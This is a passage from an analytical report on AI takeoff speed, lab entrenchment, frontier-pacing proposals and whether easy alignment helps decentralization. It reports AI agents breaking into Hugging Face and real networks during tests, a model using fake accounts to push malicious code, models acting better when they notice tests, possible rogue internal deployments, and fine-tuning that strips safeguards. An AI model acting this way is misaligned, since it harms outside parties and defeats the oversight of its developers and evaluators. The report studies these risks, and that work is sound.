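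- Gradual progress may shorten the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect long lags when capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, and shorter ones when many developers fill the spaces between levels.
- The second AI might take off more slowly, for example because its developers put more work into alignment. If it needs 10% longer, that adds 9 days to the lag in a 90-day takeoff and more than 3 months in a three-year takeoff. Here the slower takeoff helps the leader.
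- In the model, nobody can prepare a defense until the second AI is powerful enough. In a takeoff lasting years, people could use weaker AI to secure their systems long before that.

The last point seems the most important for a decentralized strategy, which depends on people building defenses during the takeoff. A slow takeoff helps because defenders start earlier, even if the lag stays the same.

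Whether one project pulls ahead could also depend on how the takeoff's speed changes over time. Bostrom, whom Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, imagined a one-year takeoff that is slow for nine months and fast for the last three. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival began the fast part. The same could happen in a takeoff that passes the three-year test. If it had 33 slow months and 3 fast ones, a project four months behind would begin the fast part a month after the leader had finished. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model doesn't account for this, because the success of an attack in the model depends only on timing and not on how much stronger the attacker is.

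More competitors make it harder for one to win. The leader has to beat every rival, and a failed attack may bring retaliation. An AI that isn't sure it is in the lead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. Fast diffusion would help by adding competitors and shortening their lag behind the leader, but it can't guarantee that they all build defenses in time.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

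A leading country might come to dominate the others without attacking anyone, just by growing faster. Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls the argument speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Like Buterin's AIs, economies on the same growth path drift apart only if growth is faster than exponential. Davidson thinks this could happen once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. If Davidson is right, though, bigger economies could grow faster than smaller ones. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

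*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. If one country starts with twice the output of another, then by the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the countries with the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country would need more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that the country leading in AI would reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The United States now produces a third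 as much as the rest of the world, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of the total.) The United States and its allies already have more than half.

Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if growth were fast enough, the leader could recover quickly, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

Forethought treats diffusion as the best objection to the idea that one actor could pull ahead. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make from scratch, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Selling access to an AI lets others train their own models on its outputs, and buyers of robots can take them apart to see how they work. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to, say, a German manufacturer, and the new machines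 would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. A slow takeoff alone may therefore not keep power balanced, because the process could take many years and still end with one bloc producing nearly everything.

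A single company would find it much harder to pull ahead. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches humans, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later added that faster doubling looked more plausible if AI software first went through a burst of rapid improvement.

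### When does an early lead last?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, models two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, two equations describe the first two gaps:

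change in quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *c* × quality gap + *e* × deployment gap

If *a* is negative, the follower catches up through diffusion, whereas if it is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the quality gap reinforces itself. The number *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and *c* measures how strongly improvements in AI lead to wider use. The last number, *e*, is always negative because deployment eventually spreads to the follower or reaches its limits.

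The gaps keep growing if *a* + *e* is positive, or if *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *e*. The second condition means that a lead can last even when technology diffuses, though faster diffusion makes this less likely. Suppose diffusion alone would halve the quality gap in five years and the deployment gap in four. If *b* and *c* are equal, the gaps grow when both are above about 0.16. If diffusion instead halved the quality gap in six months, *b* and *c* would have to be above 0.49.

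Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. Only 20% to 24% of them converged, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In about half of all the simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. In 96% of those extreme cases, the quality gap was self-reinforcing.

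These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws assumed that better AI speeds up the leader's progress. Even the fastest diffusion in the simulation takes 2.3 years to halve the quality gap. Open-weight models match earlier frontier models within months, but that lag isn't equivalent to the time it takes to halve the gap, since a follower could always match frontier models six months late and never get closer to the frontier.

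The model also leaves out alliances, alignment failures, and the possibility that catching up gets easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that including this last effect could make the gap very large but finite, rather than endlessly growing.

Slower investment didn't protect the follower much. With a three-month head start, 46% of simulations reached the 100-fold gap when investment responded quickly and 39% when it responded slowly. Where the quality gap was self-reinforcing, the leader took about ten years on average to get that far ahead, so a lead can become overwhelming even when institutions have plenty of time to notice it.

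Whether they could still do anything about it depends on the cause. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then tries hard to restrict the leader's technology and hardware. This prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where the quality gap wasn't self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of those where it was. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

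## Does a slow takeoff entrench the companies already in front?

A slow takeoff probably entrenches the small group of companies in front, though not necessarily the one that leads at the start. It gives them years to build advantages that are hard to copy, such as data centers and friendly laws, but it gives rivals the same years to catch up. Who gains more depends on why the takeoff is slow. In 2026, the leading companies began asking governments to help slow it.

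### Revenue and chips

A company with the best AI can spend what it earns on computing power for its next model, but data centers take time to build. Suppose revenue takes 18 months to become working computing power, and the leader earns 30% more than its closest rival from the same amount of computing power. If revenue alone determines how much computing power each company has next, the leader's advantage grows by a factor of 1.3 every 18 months. A one-year takeoff ends before this happens once. In a three-year takeoff it happens twice, multiplying the advantage by about 1.7, and in a six-year takeoff it happens four times, multiplying it by about 2.9.

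Revenue has grown fast enough to matter. Anthropic reports that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company has had two profitable quarters in a row.

But Karpf also describes Anthropic as "beating OpenAI at its own game", which wouldn't have happened if early revenue locked in the lead. Newcomers can also raise money before they earn any. Safe Superintelligence, a startup run by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product.

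Chips are harder to get than money when factories can't keep up with demand, because each large order leaves fewer chips for everyone else. In October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Few startups could sign such a deal, and even Anthropic now depends on a competitor for part of its supply. A longer takeoff lets incumbents reserve more chips, but it also gives manufacturers time to build more factories and end the shortage.

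The same goes for export controls, which make it harder for Chinese developers to get the best American chips. They protect American incumbents as long as China can't make comparable chips, and a slow takeoff gives China more time to learn how.

### Customers who stay

The longer customers use one company's AI, the more they build around it. Their staff learn how to use it well, and their software comes to depend on it. The company also learns from their requests and corrections.

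Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that only 11% of business customers had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25%. Both can be true because the market was growing fast, and a company can keep nearly all its old customers and still lose its lead when most of the spending is new.

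That protection for challengers would fade in a long takeoff. Once most businesses have a supplier, there are fewer new customers to win and loyalty matters more. But better AI could make switching cheaper by rewriting a customer's software to work with a different model.

### Influence in Washington

Any three-year takeoff includes at least one US congressional election, so companies have time to influence who writes the rules. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Leading companies that spend against each other are less likely to capture a regulator together, though either side's preferred rules could still favor large companies.

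Money hasn't reliably bought the AI industry the policies it wants. Much of the industry wanted a proposed ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials have come to see the AI leaders as a political liability.

Governments and leading firms can also come to need each other. The government wants the best AI for its military, the companies want contracts and protection, and each year of working together makes it harder to separate. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But by the following February it was moving to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Closer ties gave the government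 more leverage over Anthropic but did not make their interests the same.

### What everyone else can do with the time

Prices fall quickly once several companies can do the same thing. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (chunks of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Incumbents therefore can't rely for long on income from last year's models.

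Antitrust authorities can act too, but slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The case took almost five years to reach that order, while a takeoff that lasts only three years can count as slow by this report's test.

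Copying is faster, as the open-weight lag of roughly four to seven months shows. It depends, however, on strong developers continuing to release their weights, and some have pulled back:

- Meta was the best-known Western champion of open weights. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its superintelligence lab, without releasing the weights, though it hoped to open future versions.
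- Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it sold its largest model of September 2025, Qwen3-Max, only as a service.
- OpenAI went the other way in August 2025, when it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. They were weaker than its best closed ones.
- Z.ai and DeepSeek have stayed open.

Some of the biggest companies are shifting toward closed releases, but the field as a whole is not. The short lag now depends heavily on a few Chinese developers. Open weights are a good way for a challenger to win users and undercut the leaders. But a challenger that catches up has more to gain from selling access, and a long takeoff gives each challenger more time to catch up.

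### Slow by nature or slowed by agreement

Whether a slow takeoff entrenches the leading companies also depends on why it is slow. If the reason is that research gets harder, the leader's advantage shrinks, which works against the mechanisms above. A chip shortage adds to those mechanisms because incumbents already have chips.

If governments or companies agree to slow the takeoff, the effect on the leader's advantage depends mostly on the form of the agreement. A ceiling on capabilities makes the leader wait while others catch up. If a follower is seven months behind and keeps its pace, it reaches the ceiling seven months after the leader. A speed limit that slows everyone in proportion lengthens the follower's lag, as a chip shortage does. Under either agreement, incumbents can still collect revenue, buy chips and sign up customers unless the agreement limits those too.

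### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development because, they said, companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the option of a slowdown but didn't ask for an immediate one.

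In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) because AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He argues that an extra year or two would let researchers study today's models and greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

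He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage makes it easier for companies to agree, but it also worries people who don't want today's ranking to become permanent.

On November 30 Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

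Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to 90 partly to investors, who want the company to keep pace with its competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month.

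Amodei still opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. He also defends staying in front because he thinks the "race to the top" on safety, driven by competition for staff and customers, works better when the company is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the benefit doesn't justify the speedup, since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place.

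### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that incumbents shape the rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. If audits cost $20 million a year, for example, a lab with $14 billion in revenue would spend 0.14% of it on them, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%.

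Amodei partly answers this by limiting his proposals to frontier companies, so a business that adapts a small model shouldn't have to pay for embedded evaluators. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and customize. A law would have to cover those models to address that danger, which would strengthen Sacks's objection. Even if small models were exempt, a challenger would face the costs just as it reached the frontier.

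The individual proposals differ a good deal in whom they would help:

| Proposal | Likely effect on the leaders' advantage |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Raises it, because the costs weigh most on the smallest company they cover |
| Waiting period before a new model helps with research | Lowers it slightly, if followers with weaker models don't have to wait |
| Government power to block models | Could go either way, but open-weight developers may find it hardest to show that their models are safe |
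| Permission for companies to coordinate | Raises it if they also agree to limit competition |

In September Sacks had told the companies to go ahead and slow down voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he refused them an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's November essay largely answers the liability objection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite of both.

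The antitrust problem is harder. About a week after Sacks told the companies to slow down, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to do so, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever the suit's merits, it shows why companies might hesitate to coordinate without legal protection. Critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion of such protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

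These critics disagree with Sacks about what should happen instead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, so he doesn't think a company that is winning the race can be trusted to set the pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because serious government penalties back up the supervisors. Legislation could give evaluators the same backing, so this objection is a reason to make the rules public law.

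Sacks, by contrast, thinks the alarm is overblown, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". Much of the dispute depends on how large the danger is. Some entrenchment may be justified if the danger is as large as Amodei believes, but if it is small, even modest barriers to startups are not.

The charge of regulatory capture seems right that some of the rules would favor the leading companies, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole plan well. It also depends on the companies having more influence than they have shown so far. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could point to a voluntary White House accord but no new laws.

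### How much time would pacing buy?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold.

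Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new AI model. The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

| Wait before a new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
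|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These estimates assume that developers follow the rule throughout the takeoff, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. The delays are short because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Even the 60-day wait gains only about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped for one or two years. It would help even less with the slow-takeoff condition, because it delays both human-level AI and superintelligence. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, the wait delays human-level AI by about 3.5 months and superintelligence by about four, so the interval between them grows by perhaps three weeks.

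Lifland therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and the American lead isn't nearly that long. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

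A delay of a few weeks gives incumbents almost no extra time to entrench themselves, so the worry about capture is mostly about the rules that come with the delay. But a slowdown long enough to make a real difference to safety is also long enough to significantly change who holds power. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026)). That might give researchers and defenders the time they need, but it would also give whoever controls the permitted data centers and chips more than a decade to consolidate power.

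### Keeping the best models inside

Leading companies can also gain power by not selling the models they build. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to stop training new ones, while others are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

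The companies could keep the models to themselves and sell outsiders products made with them, for example in science or business software. Customers would get some of the benefits, but the companies would decide which problems the models work on and who gets the results. Competitors would lose a way to catch up, because they can't train their own models on the outputs of one they can't use. A company with a much better internal model could also enter its customers' industries instead of selling them the tool.

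Anthropic has already had to decide whether to disclose a security weakness that its unreleased models found. VandeHei and Allen report that the models discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Anthropic disclosed the attack, which needs an impractical amount of computing power. If it had been practical, one company would have known about a weakness in much of the world's future security before anyone else, and the public would have depended on that company to reveal it.

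Withholding a model also makes the real lag longer than the published one. Six months of internal use before release would turn a published lag of four to seven months into a real lag of 10 to 13, and at the upper end diffusion no longer counts as fast. If the company never releases the model, outsiders may not know how far behind they are.

The safety case for withholding models is serious. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Embedded evaluators can tell outsiders more about such models, but they don't give anyone else access to their capabilities.

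Commercial pressure discourages companies from keeping their best models secret permanently. A company that holds back its best model gives up revenue, and a competitor may release something similar. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offering price in November, so its investors may not be patient. But the pressure weakens if products made with the internal model earn as much as selling access to it would, and a slow takeoff gives the company years to build those products.

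## Does easy alignment help the other conditions or strain them?

Easy alignment both helps and strains the other conditions. It lets defenders use AI more freely and makes accidents rarer, but it also gives attackers and would-be autocrats better tools, and it probably shortens the takeoff. Which effect is larger depends on whom the AI is aligned with. In late 2026 alignment doesn't look easy even for the leading developers, so the strategy can't count on the benefits yet.

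### What defenders gain

In cybersecurity, easy alignment probably shifts the offense-defense balance toward defense, because defenders need reliable AI more than most attackers do. A hospital has to care what an AI agent breaks, but if better alignment let it trust an agent to stay within its instructions, it could leave the agent patching servers overnight. A ransomware gang would gain less from the same improvement because it doesn't have to care what its agent breaks.

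Defenders would also have fewer rogue AIs to deal with. If there are a hundred independent developers, cutting each one's chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned system from 1% to 0.1% reduces the chance of at least one such release from about 63% to about 10%.

A slow takeoff in turn makes alignment easier, because developers have longer to find a failure before they build the next model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long that can take. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. During a seven-month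 delay, capability grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every 4.7 months, but only 1.5 if it doubles every 12.

But extra time helps only with failures that show up early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Studying a model too weak to escape its developer's control reveals little about whether a stronger one would try.

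### Aligned with whom?

People use "alignment" for two goals. An AI has *user alignment* if it reliably does what the person in control of it wants. It has *social alignment* if it also avoids seriously harming everyone else, even when that person asks it to. For example, an AI with only user alignment would write ransomware if its user asked for it, while a socially aligned AI would refuse.

The easy-alignment condition is about whether a model does what its developer intends. Many developers intend their models to refuse dangerous requests, and in those cases meeting the condition gives society some protection. But a terrorist who retrains an open-weight model is also a developer, and meeting the condition then means that the model does what the terrorist intends.

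| Effect on the other conditions | With user alignment | With social alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can rely on AI | Yes | Yes, though refusals may block some legitimate security work |
| AIs cause fewer accidents | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers can misuse AI | More easily, because their tools are more reliable | Less easily, as long as the safeguards hold |
| A leader can use AI to seize power | More easily, because fewer people have to cooperate | Less easily, if the AI refuses |
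| Developers have less reason to slow down | Yes | Yes, but they have more to get right first |

Commercial pressure favors user alignment, since customers pay for AI that does what they ask and few will pay extra for refusals. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei lists Anthropic's biological safeguards among the measures that cost it most commercially. He says the company has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. A less cautious company could skip these safeguards and save the money, so user alignment may become cheap and common well before social alignment does.

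Social alignment also complicates decentralization, because somebody has to decide what the AI refuses. If three companies write the rules for most of the world's AI, they hold a kind of power that the strategy is meant to spread out. Having hundreds of developers each write their own rules would spread out that power, but an attacker could then look for the most permissive model.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

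Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many people to cooperate. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. User-aligned AI could do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials without refusing orders.

A coup plotter needs reliable agents more than a ransomware gang does, because one agent that exposes the plan or exceeds its orders could ruin the coup. So although easy alignment gives hospitals an advantage over criminals, it doesn't give defenders the same advantage in politics, where it may help the attacker most.

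The danger from obedient AI depends on how widely it is diffused. If only one government or company has it, the main worry is tyranny. Wider diffusion means that others can resist a takeover, but also that more actors can misuse the AI.

Social alignment could restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, because a socially aligned AI could refuse to help with a coup, as the Alpha unit did. Governments may not welcome such refusals. The Defense Department moved against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

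Easy alignment also strengthens the case for the strategy's main rival, a single national project. One big danger of such a project is that it could lose control of its own AI. If alignment is easy, that danger is smaller, and supporters of centralization have one less objection to answer.

### Safeguards on downloaded models

A developer's work on social alignment doesn't bind people who later use its open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can get around a model's safeguards with clever prompts, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data) until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning takes little money or effort. Licenses don't help much either. Meta's license banned military uses of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

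People who remove a model's refusals usually want it to stay obedient, and they can keep it that way. Modification can therefore remove social alignment while leaving user alignment intact. This is bad for a strategy that relies on fast diffusion, because open weights are the main way capabilities spread beyond anyone's control.

Users can also do damage without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and they warn that standard tests often miss the change. A small firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork could weaken its safeguards without knowing it.

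Closed models keep their safeguards more reliably because the provider can monitor users and repair filters, but even careful companies make mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. The gap led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

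### Does easy alignment speed up the takeoff?

Easy alignment probably speeds up the takeoff, because distrust of AI is one of the things slowing it down. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful behavior) after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. If their models had been dependable, the companies would have had less reason to slow down, and researchers calling for a wider slowdown would have had a weaker case.

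Distrust also slows research directly. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks and AI can do it in one. If people then need two weeks to check the results, the project takes three weeks in total, so it is about 3.3 times as fast. If the researchers trusted the AI enough to skip the checks, it would be ten times as fast. The better AI gets at the work, the larger the share of the project's time that goes into checking, and the more a company gains by skipping the checks.

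Companies already delegate a good deal of AI development to AI. Mowshowitz summarizes a critic's list that includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and reports that humans remain involved even though AI has taken over some parts. If alignment were easy, companies would have one less reason to keep humans involved.

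However, hard alignment doesn't reliably slow a takeoff. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. A company under that pressure may skip the two weeks of checking even when it shouldn't. The takeoff would then be just as fast and much more dangerous.

Easy alignment also makes some of the lost time unnecessary, because developers who can already make their AI reliable don't need three years to learn how. The strain falls mostly on defenders, who still need that time to install air filters and replace old control systems. An aligned AI can speed up the planning much more than the installation.

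### Many gambles or one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that many AIs may be safer than one even when alignment is hard. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs coexist, about 10% of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity.

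Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might keep some influence even when most AIs are misaligned, as small countries do by joining coalitions. They acknowledge that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders, and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling once on a single AI could be safer. They still tentatively prefer many AIs to one.

The argument depends on how many aligned AIs humanity needs. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%, so if five are enough, having many AIs is far safer than relying on one. If humanity needs twenty, the chance falls to 0.2%, and relying on one AI is much better.

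When alignment is easy, the comparison can reverse. Suppose each AI has a 99% chance of being aligned. A single AI is then safe 99% of the time, while a hundred independent ones will include at least one misaligned AI 63% of the time. Having many AIs is still the better choice if the others can contain the misaligned one, but not if a single misaligned AI can build a weapon that nobody can stop. The thought experiment therefore supports decentralization only if the condition that defense keeps pace also holds.

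The calculation also assumes that the AIs succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Developers read the same papers, train on much of the same internet text, and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. Many open-weight models are modified copies of the same few originals. A flaw in a shared method could affect all the AIs.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is some chance that alignment is perfectly correlated across all 100 AIs. In that case, there is a 10% probability that all are aligned and a 90% probability that all are misaligned. Otherwise, each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

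| Chance that all 100 AIs share one fate | Good outcome if five aligned AIs are enough | Good outcome if twenty are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 54% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a hundred AIs are no safer than one, because dividing them among different developers and owners does not spread humanity's risk.

Easy alignment could make this problem worse. The condition requires that a smaller developer can succeed with published methods, so if it holds, nearly everyone will probably use the same few methods. That is excellent if the methods work, but if they have a hidden flaw that appears only in very capable models, the AIs that defenders rely on could fail at the same time as the ones they are meant to guard against.

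There is already some evidence of shared weaknesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This doesn't show how closely the companies' failures are related, but it makes independence look like a poor default assumption.

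### How hard does alignment look in 2026?

Alignment looks hard enough that leading developers can't be sure they have achieved it. In a recent test, for example, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off and internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

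Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may notice when they are being tested. If they behave better because they notice the tests, developers would know less than they used to, since good test results would no longer predict good behavior elsewhere.

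Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The Risk Report supports this rating with a chain of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm without being caught. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its actual training methods, and its alignment tests. Each of these supports only a weaker claim, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

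Four weak arguments can together make a strong one only if they would fail for different reasons. Several could fail together if models have learned to behave well when they are observed. In a March review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, METR (2026) had already warned that models' awareness of tests could weaken the alignment results.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also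 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, so they could judge the report's reasoning better than they could judge the models. They attribute the low risk to the models' limited capability, which is worrying because that reassurance will not hold as models improve.

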